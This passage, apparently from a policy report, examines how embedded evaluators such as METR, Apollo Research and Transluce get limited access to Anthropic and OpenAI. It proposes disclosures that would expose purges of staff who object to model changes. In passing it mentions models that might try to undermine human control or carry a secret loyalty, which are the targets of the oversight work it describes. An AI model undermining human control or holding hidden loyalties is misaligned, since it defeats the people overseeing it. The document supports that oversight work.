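Embedded assessors could see much more than journalists. Anthropic and OpenAI both began admitting them in 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. The company therefore wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

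Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. The company can require them to remove certain predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

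For its study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, METR interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal headcount figures. An assessor with similar access could notice a shrinking team. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR was free to disclose that there had been redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

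METR could also disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If METR thought that objectors were losing their influence, it could perhaps say so publicly too, even if Anthropic withheld the details.

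OpenAI's assessors have narrower access. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, so an employee who feared being fired for objecting would first have to reveal himself to the company.

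Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Apollo's publication terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), would also make a purge hard to report. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee said that five colleagues had left after blocking a change, Apollo might have to omit that. It could still report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

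Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has agreed to a six-week pilot with OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This gap is important because a secret loyalty would probably appear first in an internal model. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a few people outside the company's management would learn of a problem even if the public did not.

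The assessors can at least tell the public about the limits on their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of Apollo's agreement. On 4 December, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the programme, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the restrictions might keep Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion. Transluce also plans to publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

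All these projects examine models, research or safeguards. An assessor might notice that a familiar colleague was gone, but none of the announced assessments aims to check whether staff who objected have been removed.

### Which disclosures would help most

The most useful disclosure would probably be a record of who can change an important model and who can block a change. It would reveal a purge, as well as a team that was shrinking through attrition or losing its access. Assessors could see the whole record, while the public saw only the number of people in each role, because publishing names would show spies whom to bribe or threaten. Keeping the record accurate would take work, and strict approval rules could delay an urgent repair.

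Companies could also publish, every six months, how many people were dismissed from these posts, resigned or transferred. The removals in the example would then stand out if they happened quickly. In a small group, though, colleagues and reporters could often guess who had left and how, which would be unfair to someone who left for personal reasons. A company might also keep a careless employee to avoid publishing another dismissal.

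To learn why people left, which the numbers would not show, an assessor could offer each of them a confidential interview and publish only how many said they had objected to a change in a model. Some former employees would have grudges, and some might reveal trade secrets, so the assessor would need to check their accounts and keep the details private. OpenAI would also have to let its assessors hear from employees it had not approved in advance.

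None of this would reveal a chief executive who used an unrestricted model alone. Forethought recommends that companies adopt security that binds even senior executives and share information about how they use their computing power. Assessors could review a log of every time anyone, including the chief executive, used a model without its normal safeguards. A thief might learn a great deal from such a log, because it would contain very sensitive material.

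A company that admits assessors voluntarily can also remove them. Anthropic planned to propose, by 15 December 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Governments could require a company to announce within a few days that it had ended an assessor's access. The company could still end access immediately to stop a leak, but outsiders would learn of the removal about as quickly as they learn that a president has dismissed a general.
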